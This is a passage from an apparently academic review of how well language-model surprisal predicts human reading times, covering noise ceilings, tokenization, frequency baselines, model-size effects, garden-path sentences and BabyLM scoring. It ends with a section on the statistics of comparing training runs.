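Suppose words differ in how long they really take, with a variance of 400 (a standard deviation of 20 milliseconds), and individual readings scatter around these values with a variance of 10,000 (a standard deviation of 100). Averaging over n readers divides the second number by n. The most that any property of the words could explain is then:

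ceiling = 400 / (400 + 10,000/n)

If surprisal accounts for a quarter of the real differences between words, the results are:

| Readers averaged | Highest possible R² | R² from surprisal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.8% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 28.6% | 7.1% |
| 100 | 80.0% | 20.0% |

The same surprisals explain 1% of the variance in how long one person spends reading each word, but 20% of the variance in how long people spend on each word on average. Both figures are correct, and they differ only because of how many people the researcher averaged.

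The middle column is the noise ceiling, the best score that any model could get on data this noisy. In practice, researchers have to estimate it, for example by splitting the readers at random into two halves, averaging each half, and correlating the two sets of averages. With 100 readers in the example, the halves would correlate at about 0.67, and a standard correction for using only half the readers raises this to 0.80, the true ceiling. An R² of 20% is a quarter of the ceiling with 100 readers but over two-thirds of it with 10.

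Kajikawa and colleagues average reading times across readers, partly to keep the computation manageable, and acknowledge that the regression then can't account for differences between people. *Beyond Static and Linear* keeps each reader's times separate and uses a mixed-effects regression, which gives each reader their own baseline speed and sensitivity to every predictor.

Noise ceilings also differ between eye-tracking and self-paced reading. *To Words and Beyond* (2026) had language models predict reading times directly, through prompts and extra training, instead of using surprisal. R² stayed close to 0.6 on OneStop's eye-tracking data even far into a sentence. On self-paced data it fell to nearly zero beyond about the 25th word, and the paper suggests that the noise ceiling may limit the predictions. A low score on self-paced reading may therefore be due to noise in the data.

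### What counts as a word

Adding up token surprisals to get a word's surprisal causes a problem when the tokenizer attaches the space to the beginning of the next word, as many do. The token is then " bark" rather than "bark", and its probability may include cases where the next token is "ing". The sum therefore measures how surprising it is that the text continues with those letters, whether or not the word ends there. Across a whole vocabulary, word probabilities computed this way can add up to more than one, because the probability of "barking" is also included in the probability of "bark".

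Two papers from 2024, one by Byung-Doh Oh and William Schuler and one by Tiago Pimentel and Clara Meister, proposed moving the space to the end of the word. Suppose " bark" has a probability of 0.01 after "The dogs", a space follows " bark" 60% of the time, and a space follows "dogs" 90% of the time. The corrected probability is:

0.01 × 0.6 / 0.9 = 0.0067

Dividing by 0.9 removes the probability of the space before "bark", because that space now counts as part of "dogs". The surprisal of "bark" rises from 4.6 to 5.0 nats. The correction is larger for words that often continue into longer ones, so it doesn't shift every word's surprisal by the same amount.

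Kiegeland and colleagues think this repair is incomplete. The first word of a text has no space before it, so the repair's mathematics treats "Hale" in "Hale cited Levy" and "Hale" in "Levy cited Hale" as different words. Punctuation is a bigger practical problem, because a comma separates clauses in "end, he said" but is part of a number in "1,000", and no fixed list of boundary symbols can handle both.

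They propose that the researcher first choose the units, then convert the model's probabilities into probabilities for those units by summing over all the token sequences that spell them out. "Don't" could be one unit or two ("do" and "n't"), depending on the question, even though GPT-2 splits it into "don" and "'t". The choice can't be left to a tokenizer. In Chinese, for example, the characters 乒乓球拍卖完了 can mean that the ping-pong ball auction is over or that the ping-pong paddles have sold out, depending on where one word ends and the next begins.

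This argument about definitions is sound, but its effect on published results for English is probably small at most words, since studies like that of Kajikawa and colleagues already exclude words with punctuation.

### How common a word is

Frequency matters more because common words tend to be predictable, so frequency and surprisal explain much of the same variation in reading time. The comparison attributes this shared variation to the baseline, which includes frequency. If the frequency estimates are poor, surprisal can account for some of the frequency effect they miss. A language model would then seem to capture the effect of context when it had only provided a better estimate of word frequency.

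Researchers usually take frequencies from a word list or a large corpus that has nothing to do with the model. Hopton, Re and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Estimation of Unigram Surprisal in Computational Psycholinguistics*, argue that both numbers should come from the same model. They have the model generate a large amount of text and count the words in it. The negative logarithm of a word's overall frequency is its unigram surprisal, so the two can go side by side. They compare "salt" and "coriander" after "The soup was seasoned with", using a multilingual model called mGPT (the figures are in bits):

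| | Salt | Coriander |
|---|---|---|
| Surprisal in context | 2.96 | 8.58 |
| Unigram surprisal, from a word list | 14.62 | 20.10 |
| Unigram surprisal, from the model | 19.63 | 31.52 |
| Help from context, using the word list | 11.66 | 11.52 |
| Help from context, using the model | 16.67 | 22.94 |

The last two rows show unigram surprisal minus surprisal in context. The soup context makes both words more likely by the same factor if unigram surprisal comes from the word list, but makes "coriander" more likely by a much larger factor if it comes from the model's own count.

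The model's counts make English words look rarer than they are to an English reader, because mGPT generates text in dozens of languages. A regression would correct for this if the estimate for every word shifted equally, but the estimate for "salt" shifts by 5 bits and the one for "coriander" by 11. The two estimates can also be consistent with each other without matching the reader's experience. Hopton and colleagues list cognitive plausibility as a separate principle and mention evidence that counts from film and television subtitles do well by that standard.

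They compared the two kinds of estimate on reading data from eleven languages. Using the model's own counts significantly changed the contributions of some predictors. But as in an earlier study, frequency could still predict reading time better than surprisal in context did. Surprisal still adds something to frequency, but the gains under discussion account for the smaller part of what makes a word slow to read.

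### How much context the model sees

*From Exposure to Expectation* used mGPT to compute surprisal for the Spanish MECO texts, varying how many preceding words the model received. The standardised effect of surprisal on total reading time was 0.050 with 3 words, 0.057 with 5, 0.062 with 10 and 0.073 with 20. The effect with 3 words was therefore more than two-thirds as large as the effect with 20.

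Kajikawa and colleagues tested 28 context lengths on the English corpora with four sizes of GPT-2. Surprisal generally fit reading times best with 500 to 1,000 tokens of context, but on most measures there was also a smaller peak at around two to four tokens, followed by a dip. Researchers who stopped at 20 tokens could therefore conclude that more context makes surprisal a worse predictor of reading times, while those who tested up to 1,000 would conclude the opposite.

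Each UCL sentence stands alone, so the set can't be used to measure any benefit from long contexts. BabyLM's reading score therefore tests expectations within a sentence.

### What the BabyLM score measures

The challenge's own description of this score is misleading. In their report on the 2025 edition, Charpentier and colleagues call it a correlation between a word's surprisal and the time people spent reading it, and say that a higher correlation means a more human-like model. But among the entrants, Capone, Bondielli and Lenci (2025) list the reading tasks under change in R² in *CLASS-IT*, and Meyer says that the score is the percentage by which surprisal improves the prediction of reading times.

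Yang and colleagues give the most exact account, based on the 2026 software. The software fits a regression with length, frequency and other controls, adds the language model's predictions, and reports q from the formula above, multiplied by 100. A reading score of 8 means surprisal explains 8% of the variance that the baseline predictors left unexplained. A rise in R² from 20% to 24% therefore scores 5, not 4.

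The 2025 score was probably of the same kind. Choshen and colleagues say that the 2026 software builds on the 2025 version, and reading scores in the 2025 report's training curves range from 0 to about 0.08, which fits a gain in explained variance better than a plain correlation. It is less certain whether the 2025 version also divided by the share of variance left unexplained.

This kind of score ignores whether surprisal rises or falls with reading time, so a model whose surprisals were high exactly where people read fast would score as well as one with the opposite pattern. Yang and colleagues also don't mention held-out data. If the software computes the score on the same words it fits, no model can score below zero, and a useless one will score slightly above zero. With 1,500 words, a column of random numbers would typically score a little under 0.1, which is too small to matter next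 to a score of 5.

Published scores still vary a great deal:

| Source | Eye-tracking | Self-paced | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Mask and You Shall Receive*, 10M words | 8.1–9.4 | 3.3–4.2 | – |
| Meyer, 10M and 100M words | – | – | 1.6–6.9 |
| Leaderboard entries in Yang and colleagues, 10M words | – | – | 1.8–8.2 |

Part of this comes from which score each paper reports. Eye-tracking scores are at least twice as high as self-paced reading scores, and the combined score appears to be the plain average of the two. A model that scored 9 on eye tracking and 4 on self-paced reading would get a combined score of 6.5.

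Real differences between models account for much of the rest. Meyer evaluated four models at each corpus size in the same way, and at 100 million words their scores ranged from 1.56 for his own causal model to 6.93 for the GPT-2 baseline. Dividing by the unexplained share can't produce this range, because the baseline predictors are the same for every model and the division multiplies all the scores by the same number. For the division to turn a score of 1 into a 9, the baseline predictors alone would have to explain 89% of the variance.

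Some reports don't fit the pattern. Capone and colleagues found that most of the official 2025 baselines scored almost zero, while their own models with 100 million parameters did far better than their 140-million versions. They connect this with earlier findings that smaller models often match human reading better. But their two sizes also had different vocabularies, of 16,384 and 32,000 tokens, which changes how many words split into pieces. *What is the Best Sequence Length for BABYLM?* (2025) reports best results of about 0.45 for eye-tracking and 0.35 for self-paced reading, which it calls accuracy. These would be far below the other published scores if they are percentages, and several times higher than any of them if they are proportions. It is safest to compare reading scores only when they come from the same software version and use the same measure.

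These numbers are small, but they can determine rankings because the reading score has the same weight as BLiMP in the overall average. On the 10-million-word leaderboard of September 2026, the model by Yang and colleagues led the best entry from another team by 0.45 points overall. Its reading score was 8.20, against 5.42 for the other entry. Divided by nine, that difference accounts for 0.31 points of the lead.

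## Whether a better fit to reading times means a more human-like model

The BabyLM organisers describe a model with a higher reading score as more human-like. The inference behind this is that if model A's surprisal predicts reading times better than model B's, A processes language more as people do. It depends on three assumptions:

1. Readers slow down on a word in proportion to their own surprisal, as surprisal theory holds.
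2. If A's surprisals predict the slowing better, they are closer to the readers' own.
3. Systems with similar surprisals produce them in similar ways.

The third assumption is doubtful because different processes can produce the same answer, as when a child and a pocket calculator both add 7 and 5 to get 12. The other two assumptions can be tested, but a reading score tests them together, so a low score could mean either that the model's predictions differ from the reader's expectations or that something besides expectation slows people down.

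### Larger models that fit worse

Early results were consistent with the inference. In 2018, Adam Goodkind and Klinton Bicknell found that n-gram models and LSTMs predicted reading times better the lower their perplexity. Perplexity is 2 to the power of a model's average surprisal in bits, so a perplexity of 32 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among 32 equally likely words. In 2020, Ethan Wilcox and colleagues found much the same with a set of models that included transformers. People are presumably good at predicting their own language, so it made sense that models that predicted it better would resemble them more.

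In *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit …?*, Oh and Schuler (2022) then found the opposite in 17 pretrained transformers from three families (GPT-2, GPT-Neo and OPT), ranging from 124 million to 66 billion parameters. On both the Natural Stories self-paced reading data and the Dundee eye-tracking data, surprisal from the smallest model in each family fit reading times best, and the fit got worse as the models got larger. The trend was statistically significant in five of the six combinations of family and dataset.

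The two sets of results are compatible if fit first rises with model quality and then falls. The models in the 2020 study were much weaker, and their surprisals generally fit reading times worse than those of any pretrained model Oh and Schuler tested.

Oh and Schuler also looked for the words on which the larger models did worst. These were mostly names, other nouns and adjectives, and the regression predicted reading times that were too short for them. On such words, the largest model's average surprisal was typically more than 2 bits below the smallest model's. "Presley" is easy for a language model to predict after "Elvis", but people take longer to process a name like this than a common noun phrase such as "a singer".

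The regression also predicted too long a reading time on some function words, such as "could" and "and", even though the models differed little there. This happens because the regression has to use one rate of milliseconds per bit for every word. Here is an invented example with two words and no other predictors:

| | Name | Function word |
|---|---|---|
| Actual slowdown | 48 ms | 16 ms |
| Small model's surprisal | 12 bits | 4 bits |
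| Prediction at 4 ms per bit | 48 ms | 16 ms |
| Large model's surprisal | 8 bits | 4 bits |
| Prediction at 5.6 ms per bit | 44.8 ms | 22.4 ms |

The small model fits perfectly at 4 milliseconds per bit. The large model's surprisal for the name is too low, so its best-fitting rate rises to 5.6 milliseconds per bit. That rate still underpredicts the reading time for the name and now overpredicts it for the function word. An error on names can therefore distort the predicted reading times for words to which both models assign the same surprisal.

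### Explanations for the decline

The simplest explanation for large models' worse fit to reading times is that they were trained on too much text. In *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best*, Oh and Schuler (2023) varied the number of parameters and the amount of training text separately. Most models of current sizes fit reading times best after about two billion tokens, then got steadily worse. They conclude that the amount of training data mainly causes the decline, although a model also needs a certain size to fit well at all.

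A 2024 study by Oh and others linked this to rare words. Trained on enough text, a large model can predict words that most readers would find unexpected, so its surprisals on those words are too low. This fits the errors on names and would also explain why word frequency adds more to the regression as models get better, since frequency can make up for some of the missing surprisal.

However, the amount of training text can't be the whole explanation. In their 2022 paper, Oh and Schuler estimate that OPT trained on about 180 billion tokens and GPT-2 on about 15 billion, yet OPT fit reading times better than GPT-2 at the same model size. The best fit also comes at two billion tokens, which is more than ten times what a 13-year-old has heard.

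Another possibility is that the models had seen the test texts in training. Most of the passages in reading studies are online, and a model that had memorised one would have unrealistically low surprisals on it. Larger models memorise more, so this could produce the whole pattern.

*The Inverse Scaling Effect of Pre-Trained Language Model Surprisal* (Oh, Zhu and Schuler, 2025) tested this in two ways. The first was to search the Pythia models' training text, the Pile, and an open copy of GPT-2's training text for the longest stretch shared with each passage in five English reading corpora. Only the Provo corpus had passages that appeared in full, and most of those occurred fewer than ten times among billions of tokens.

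They then trained models with 28, 70 and 162 million parameters on 20.9 billion tokens of the Pile, chosen so that no more than 11 tokens in a row matched any test passage. The larger models still fit reading times worse on all five corpora. When the team trained the models further on the test passages, fit fell most for the larger ones. Leakage could therefore exaggerate the decline in fit with size, but it isn't the cause. The search would have missed paraphrases, though these seem unlikely to matter much when exact copies are so rare.

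Michaelov and Levy (2026), in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, offer a different explanation, based on how fast people read. Readers usually spend less than 250 milliseconds on a word, and an eye movement takes at least 110 milliseconds to prepare. Readers therefore often decide to leave a word within about 450 milliseconds of first seeing the previous one. The brain is then still retrieving the previous word's meaning, so it can't yet have fully worked that word into the sentence. Any prediction that affects the first look at a word must therefore at least sometimes use a shallow version of the context, perhaps just the last word or two.

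They tested this on the Provo corpus. Among n-gram models built from six large text collections, those using no context or only one preceding word correlated best with reading times, and the correlation weakened as the context grew longer. They then followed ten Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters through training. The correlation between a model's surprisals and reading times tended to peak when its surprisals most resembled those of short n-grams, after around two billion tokens of training.

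These are plain correlations, without baseline predictors. A unigram model, which uses no context, measures only word frequency, so part of Michaelov and Levy's finding may be that early checkpoints reflect frequency more closely.

If their account is right, it weakens the case that a model with a better fit to reading times is more human-like. A model would fit reading times best by resembling a table of word pairs, which can't connect a verb to a subject six words earlier. People can make that connection, even if it barely affects how long they first look at the verb.

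### Chinese readers

*A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal* shows that the decline isn't universal. For the study, the researchers trained five models of different sizes on the same 30 billion tokens of Chinese and tested them on three eye-tracking corpora. GECO-CN contains a detective novel, HKP contains news reports and MECO contains encyclopedia-style passages. The table gives the gain in log-likelihood from surprisal, averaged over the later part of training:

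| Corpus and measure | 14M | 70M | 160M | 410M | 1.4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novel, first fixation | 194 | 458 | 579 | 661 | 676 |
| Novel, gaze duration | 990 | 1,086 | 1,206 | 1,249 | 1,322 |
| Novel, total time | 1,216 | 2,219 | 2,506 | 2,610 | 2,642 |
| News, first fixation | 135 | 128 | 110 | 83 | 78 |
| News, gaze duration | 221 | 237 | 227 | 179 | 170 |
| News, total time | 365 | 488 | 508 | 396 | 396 |
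| Encyclopedia, first fixation | 42 | 37 | 40 | 24 | 14 |
| Encyclopedia, gaze duration | 99 | 82 | 81 | 54 | 28 |
| Encyclopedia, total time | 100 | 103 | 100 | 68 | 28 |

The gains are totals, so they are comparable only within a corpus. On the novel, larger models fit better on every measure. On the encyclopedia passages, the largest model's gain was about a third or less of the smallest model's. On the news reports, the largest model fit worse than the smallest on first fixations but slightly better on total time.

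So the ranking of the same five models by "human-likeness" depends on what people read and on which part of the eye movement record the researcher uses. A researcher with data only from the novel would have concluded that larger models are more human-like, and one with data only from the encyclopedia passages, the reverse.

The n-gram account explains only part of this. In the news and encyclopedia data, fit declined as the models' surprisals moved away from those of a trigram model. But the largest model's correlation with the trigram model fell by 0.19 on both the novel and the news. After its fit peaked, the model lost only 1% to 3% of its gain on the novel, compared with 24% to 41% on the news.

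Storytelling alone doesn't seem to reverse the trend, although the novel is the only story among the three. The English GECO corpus also uses a novel, an Agatha Christie detective story, and the larger models in Oh and colleagues' leakage-free experiment fit its reading times worse. However, the two studies differ in language, readers and models.

### Memory limits, grammar and fit

A transformer has a memory advantage over human readers, apart from any difference in how much they have read. It uses a mechanism called attention to weigh earlier tokens when it predicts the next one, and it can retrieve any token in its context exactly, whereas people quickly forget the exact words of a sentence. If a better fit to reading times means a more human-like model, giving a model a more human-like memory should improve the fit.

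*Human-like fleeting memory improves language learning but impairs reading time prediction* (2025) tested this on small GPT-2-style models with about 14 million parameters. The researchers multiplied the attention to each earlier token by a retention value. The value is 1 for the most recent tokens, which act as a short perfect buffer, and then falls with distance:

retention(d) = 1 − [(d − E + 1) / (n − E)]^(1/(eα))

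In this formula, d is the distance in tokens, E is the length of the buffer, n is the length of the context window, e is about 2.72 and α sets how fast the memory fades. The main experiments used a buffer of 10 tokens and an α of 2. With a window of 256 tokens, for instance, a token 10 places back would keep 64% of its weight, one 20 places back would keep 44%, and one 100 places back would keep 17%.

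They trained ten models with forgetting and ten without on each of the two BabyLM corpora. Each forgetting model had a twin that started from the same random weights and saw the data in the same order. The table gives the average change due to forgetting, with 95% confidence intervals:

| | 10M words | 100M words |
|---|---|---|
| BLiMP accuracy, in points | +1.0 (0.5 to 1.5) | +2.3 (1.4 to 3.2) |
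| Log-likelihood gain, Natural Stories | −176 (−254 to −96) | −98 (−165 to −23) |
| Log-likelihood gain, Dundee | −17 (−30 to −4) | −18 (−32 to −5) |

Forgetting helped the models learn grammar and predict text, but their surprisals predicted human reading times less well. The benefit depended on the buffer that protected the most recent tokens. When forgetting began with the immediately preceding token, the models became slightly worse at predicting text.

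The losses in fit are small per reading time. Oh and Schuler's filtered version of Natural Stories has about 770,000 reading times. If the number here is similar, a total of −176 nats would be a loss of about 0.0002 nats per reading time. The evidence for an effect comes from its consistency between twins.

The usual explanations for worse fit, too much training text and too much memorisation, don't work here. Counting repeats, the models went through about two billion words, which is near the point where Oh and Schuler found that fit starts to decline. But the amount of text can't explain the difference, because the twins without forgetting went through the same number of words. The models with forgetting lost most of their fit on rare words, but the loss didn't come from predicting too short a reading time there, as it should if they had memorised too much.

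Forgetting may help a model with grammar simply because most grammatical dependencies are short, and a model with forgetting built in doesn't have to learn to favor nearby words. That would be useful whether or not it made the model's moment-to-moment expectations more like a human reader's.

This is only one kind of forgetting, and earlier studies had found that favouring recent words improves fit. *Beyond Static and Linear* (2026) therefore compared several kinds of forgetting in the same setting. The researchers trained two-layer and four-layer transformers on the two BabyLM corpora and two billion tokens of the Pile, for six combinations of model size and corpus. They averaged each result over three seeds and tested it on six English reading corpora.

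| Constraint | What reduces attention to a word | Fit compared with the plain transformer |
|---|---|---|
| ALiBi | Its distance | Higher in 2 of 6 settings, not significantly |
| Fixed window | A cut-off at 2, 3 or 5 tokens in each layer | Significantly lower in all 6 |
| Forgetting gate | Which words come in between | Not significantly higher in any |
| Stick-breaking | How much attention the words in between receive | Not significantly higher in any |

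A constraint based on the words in between had the best fit in five of the six settings. This hints that similar words interfere with each other in memory, as some theories propose, but no constraint fit significantly better than the plain transformer.

The window result also bears on the n-gram account. If reading times mostly reflect the last word or two, models limited to a few tokens should do well, but they did worst. One reason may be that the baseline in this study already included word frequency, which would remove much of a short n-gram's advantage. These small models were also trained with the windows in place, which may have made them worse at predicting text in general.

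Among the models with fixed constraints, those with lower perplexity tended to fit reading times better, with a correlation of −0.92 between perplexity and the gain in log-likelihood. At BabyLM's scale, a better reading score may therefore often mean only that a model is better at predicting text.

Better grammar scores again did not mean a better fit to reading times when researchers changed the strength of a constraint during training. From the fourth pass through the data onwards, a model whose forgetting gate started strong and gradually relaxed, roughly as a child's memory grows, scored higher on BLiMP than any model with a fixed constraint. But the model with a fixed forgetting gate still predicted reading times better. Researchers might therefore choose one model to study how children learn grammar and another to study adult reading.

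### Garden-path sentences

The studies so far used ordinary text, where the score averages over many constructions and no single one dominates. Experiments with sentences built to test a particular construction can reveal errors that this average hides.

In a garden-path sentence, the opening words suggest a structure that turns out to be wrong. "The girl fed the lamb remained calm" is grammatical, but most people have trouble with it because they take "fed" as the main verb, so that the girl is feeding the lamb, and then have no place for "remained". In the correct reading, someone fed the lamb to the girl, and she remained calm. Adding "who was" removes the problem, as in "The girl who was fed the lamb remained calm." The garden-path effect is the extra time people spend on "remained" and the next few words when "who was" is missing.

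Surprisal theory has an explanation. The early words make the correct structure seem unlikely, so "remained" has a high surprisal. The theory also predicts how large the effect should be, because a bit of surprisal should cost the same time in every sentence. Marten van Schijndel and Tal Linzen used this in a 2021 study to test the theory:

1. Measure reading times on ordinary sentences, and fit a regression to find how many milliseconds each bit of surprisal adds.
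2. Calculate how much higher the model's surprisal is in the garden-path version than in the unambiguous one.
3. Multiply the two, and compare the result with the extra time that people actually took.

Kuan-Jung Huang and colleagues applied this method in 2024 to self-paced reading data from 2,000 people. According to *Why are language models less surprised than humans?* (Timkey, Dillon and Linzen, 2026), readers took more than 300 milliseconds longer over the three critical words. GPT-2's surprisal was about 4 bits higher, and each extra bit added roughly 2 milliseconds of reading time in ordinary sentences. The predicted slowdown was therefore about 8 milliseconds, nearly 40 times too small.

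No plausible adjustment to either number closes this gap. At 2 milliseconds per bit, a 300-millisecond delay would require 150 bits of extra surprisal, which would make the critical words about 10⁴⁵ times less probable in the garden-path version. If the difference were really 4 bits, each bit would have to add 75 milliseconds, and a word with 10 bits more surprisal than another would take three-quarters of a second longer to read, far more than in ordinary reading.

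GPT-2 still gets the direction right, so a test that only asked which version has the higher surprisal would count this as a success.

### Fewer interpretations at once

One way to defend surprisal theory is to suppose that language models keep more interpretations of a sentence open than people do. For example, after "The girl fed the lamb", a model might give the main-verb reading a probability of 99% and the correct reading 1%. If the next word, "remained", had a probability of one in a million under the main-verb reading and one in fifty under the correct one, the model would give it an overall probability of about 0.0002, which is a surprisal of 12.3 bits. For a person who had dropped the correct reading, the surprisal would be 19.9 bits.

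Timkey and colleagues tested this idea with recurrent neural network grammars, which predict a sentence's structure along with its words. Unlike with GPT-2, researchers can set how many candidate structures, or parses, these models keep at each word. The team trained 20 of them, half on the 100-million-word BabyLM corpus and half on 42 million words of another corpus, and varied the number of parses from 1 to 1,000.

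Limiting the number of parses made the predicted effects larger, as long as the limit wasn't too severe. The effects were generally largest with between 2 and 10 parses. With only one, the parses were so poor that "remained" was almost as unexpected in the unambiguous sentence as in the ambiguous one. But the predicted effects were far smaller than the human effects at every setting.

The team also removed by hand every parse with the correct reading, leaving the model with only the wrong one, but the predicted slowdown was still far too small. Ordinary sentences raised another problem for the idea. For these, surprisal fit reading times better as the number of parses increased, with the improvement levelling off at around 25. If people had one fixed limit on parses, the same number should work best for both kinds of sentence.

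This is good evidence against the number of parses as the main cause, but the models could still be part of the cause. For a reader who is sure that "fed" is the main verb, "remained" is close to impossible, so its surprisal should be very high. These networks still gave it an appreciable probability, perhaps because no neural model trained on real text treats any word as impossible. In the invented example, committing to the wrong reading adds 7.6 bits of surprisal, which predicts a delay of about 15 milliseconds, and a model with a stricter grammar would predict a longer one.

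A model that gave "remained" a probability of zero would instead overestimate the difficulty, since the word's surprisal would be infinite and people do eventually read on. They presumably recover by going back and finding another structure, which linguists call reanalysis. Surprisal measures how unexpected a word is and doesn't separately account for the effort of reanalysis.

In an earlier eye-tracking study, Timkey and colleagues found that surprisal could account for the garden-path effect when readers didn't go back to earlier words, but it greatly underpredicted how often they went back. This points to reanalysis as the missing part of the explanation, and Timkey and colleagues suggest that a sudden jump in surprisal might trigger it.

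### Predicting reading times from inside the model

Researchers usually compute surprisal from a model's final layer, but earlier layers might match readers better. In 2025, Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues computed it at intermediate layers with the logit lens, which converts a layer's hidden state into word probabilities as if that layer were the last. Surprisal from the intermediate layers of larger models fit human data as well as surprisal from smaller models, and sometimes better. Earlier layers matched gaze durations more closely, while later layers matched slower measures, including Maze times and the N400, a brain response that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word appears.

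A large model's poor fit may therefore be due more to the layer the researcher chose than to the model. But a researcher who can choose among dozens of layers is also more likely to find one that fits well.

Tsipidi, Kiegeland and colleagues (2026), in *Probing for Reading Times*, went further and predicted reading times from the hidden states themselves. For each word, they gave a regression all 2,048 numbers from one layer of mGPT, with a penalty to keep it from fitting noise. They tested it on unseen parts of Provo and of MECO in five languages. For Provo, the table shows how much each predictor lowered the average squared error, in square milliseconds, compared with the baseline:

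| Measure | Surprisal | Best layer's hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| First fixation | 2.3 | 17.9 |
| Gaze duration | 40.0 | 57.2 |
| Total time | 290.6 | 198.1 |

The second of the 24 layers did best in all three cases. Its hidden states beat surprisal on the two early measures, but surprisal, which is a single number, did better on total time.

The pattern is less regular elsewhere. An early layer also predicted total time better than surprisal did in the English part of MECO and in Hebrew. Surprisal predicted gaze duration better in Greek, Hebrew, Russian and Turkish. In Turkish, even the best layer predicted first fixations and gaze durations slightly worse than the baseline alone. The results also varied widely between test portions, and the table favors hidden states because it shows the best of 24 layers.

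Early layers may predict reading times because they mostly record which word is present, not because they resemble the first stage of human reading. A regression with 2,048 numbers can use this information to learn that certain kinds of words take longer to read, beyond what length and frequency predict. Tsipidi and colleagues repeated the analysis with shuffled reading times to rule out random associations, but this doesn't rule out the word-identity explanation. A comparison with an untrained model would help, because its early layers would also distinguish words, but the team considered it too resource-intensive to run.

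### Poor models of readers, or an incomplete theory of reading

These misfits could have two general explanations. One is that surprisal theory is right but language models' predictions differ from readers' expectations, because the models have learned too many names, retain all of the preceding text or track too many parses at once. The other is that reading time depends on more than expectation, so even a model that perfectly matched readers' expectations would leave much of reading time unexplained.

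The errors on names fit the first explanation best, since few readers can predict obscure surnames as well as a model trained on hundreds of billions of tokens. Garden-path sentences fit the second better, because the gap is too large for small differences in expectation to explain and seems to arise mostly when people go back and reread. Each explanation probably accounts for a different part of the data.

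We can't safely conclude from a better fit to reading times that a model is more human-like. If surprisal doesn't fully explain reading times, a model could fit better because its surprisals correlate with something else, such as word frequency. A model with more human-like expectations could also fit worse because the regression leaves out reanalysis. The fleeting-memory models may be an example, although their forgetting could also simply be a poor imitation of human forgetting.

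The most direct way to separate the two explanations is to measure people's expectations without a language model. A researcher could run a large cloze test on "The girl fed the lamb" and count the continuations that need the correct reading of the garden-path sentence. If one person in a thousand produced one, that structure would have a surprisal of about 10 bits, which predicts a slowdown of only 20 milliseconds at GPT-2's rate. The theory would then fail with human probabilities too. If nobody produced one, the question would stay open, because cloze tests can't measure very low probabilities.

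If large models predict reading times on ordinary text poorly because they encode more knowledge than most readers have, they should do better for readers who know the subject. For example, surprisal from a large model should predict a jazz critic's reading times on an article full of musicians' names better than a novice's, and the model size that fits best should be larger for the critic. If the best size were the same for both, this explanation would be less likely.

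Eye-tracking could also separate first looks from rereading in the same sentences. If the theory is incomplete, its predictions should fail mainly where people reread, even when the probabilities come from the readers. If the models' probabilities are the problem, replacing them with the readers' own should improve the predictions for both first looks and rereading.

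## Why repeated training runs change the comparison

After training on 10 million words under BabyLM's limit on passes, RecursiveGPT scores 72.2% on BLiMP and the GPT-BERT baseline scores 71.7%. That half-point difference could support two claims. The first is that this particular trained RecursiveGPT model gets more pairs right than this particular trained GPT-BERT model. The second is that the method of sending text through the same block of parameters many times teaches a model more grammar than GPT-BERT's method does.

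Someone choosing which of the two models to download needs only the first claim, which can be tested with one model of each kind. The second claim is about training methods, so it also covers models that nobody has trained yet. Every training run starts from random weights and processes the text in a random order, both determined by a number called the seed. A different seed would have produced a different model with a different score, so testing the second claim takes several runs of each method.

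Sampling error is the uncertainty from testing on a finite set of items. The same model would score slightly differently on another 67,000 pairs from the same templates. Training variance is the spread of scores across runs that differ only in their seed. Adding test items reduces sampling error but has almost no effect on training variance.

### A gap of 0.7 points on BLiMP

Suppose a researcher trains one model with method A and one with method B, and they score 70.7% and 70.0% on BLiMP's 67,000 pairs. The usual measure of sampling error is the standard error, which Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends printing beside every score. For an accuracy p on n independent items, it is:

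√(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.70 × 0.30 / 67,000) = 0.0018, or 0.18 points

A score on BabyLM's filtered version of BLiMP, which has 59,875 pairs, has a standard error of 0.19 points. If two scores each have a standard error of 0.18 points, the standard error of their difference is √(0.18² + 0.18²), or about 0.25 points. A gap of 0.7 points is 2.8 times that, and two equally accurate models would produce a gap at least this large only about once in 200 tries.

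The evidence looks stronger still if the researcher compares the two models' answers on each pair. Miller recommends this item-by-item analysis because models tend to find the same items hard. McNemar's test does this using only the items on which the models disagree. Suppose only A's model is right on 7,270 pairs and only B's is right on 6,800. If the models were equally good, each of these 14,070 disagreements would be a coin toss, and the two counts would typically differ by around √14,070, or 119. The actual difference is 470, about four times as much.

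So A's model is almost certainly better than B's on pairs like these. But both calculations treat the two sets of parameters as fixed, so neither shows whether A's training method is better than B's.

To compare two training methods, a researcher needs to know how much scores vary between seeds. Alves and Vicente (2026), in *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks for Small Language Models*, trained four kinds of small model ten times each on BabyLM's 10-million-word corpus and found a standard deviation of about 0.6 points on BLiMP. The difference between two single runs then has a standard deviation of √(0.6² + 0.6²), or 0.85 points. Two runs of the same method would be at least 0.7 points apart about 40% of the time.

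Power is the probability that an experiment detects a real difference of a given size. The number of runs per method needed to detect a gap δ, when the seed standard deviation is σ, is roughly:

runs = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

The 1.96 keeps false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power at 80%. For a difference of half a point and a σ of 0.6, the formula gives 22.6, so the researcher needs 23 runs of each method. Detecting a difference half that size would take about four times as many runs.

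| Runs per method | Smallest gap detected 80% of the time |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1.8 points |
| 5 | 1.2 points |
| 10 | 0.8 points |
| 23 | 0.5 points |

The table's values are slightly more conservative than the formula's when there are few runs, because they account for the uncertainty in estimating σ from those same runs.

Other tests can be much noisier than BLiMP. The three BLaLM runs scored 13%, 33% and 15% on entity tracking, a standard deviation of 11 points. With that much variation, detecting a five-point improvement would take more than 70 runs per method.

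### Pairs from the same template

The standard error of 0.18 points also treats BLiMP's 67,000 pairs as independent, although they come from only 67 templates.

Miller's remedy is the clustered standard error. It adds a term to the ordinary variance for each pair of items in the same cluster. The term is positive if the model scored above its average on both items or below it on both. The more strongly scores within a cluster are correlated, the larger the standard error. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, accounting for clusters raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

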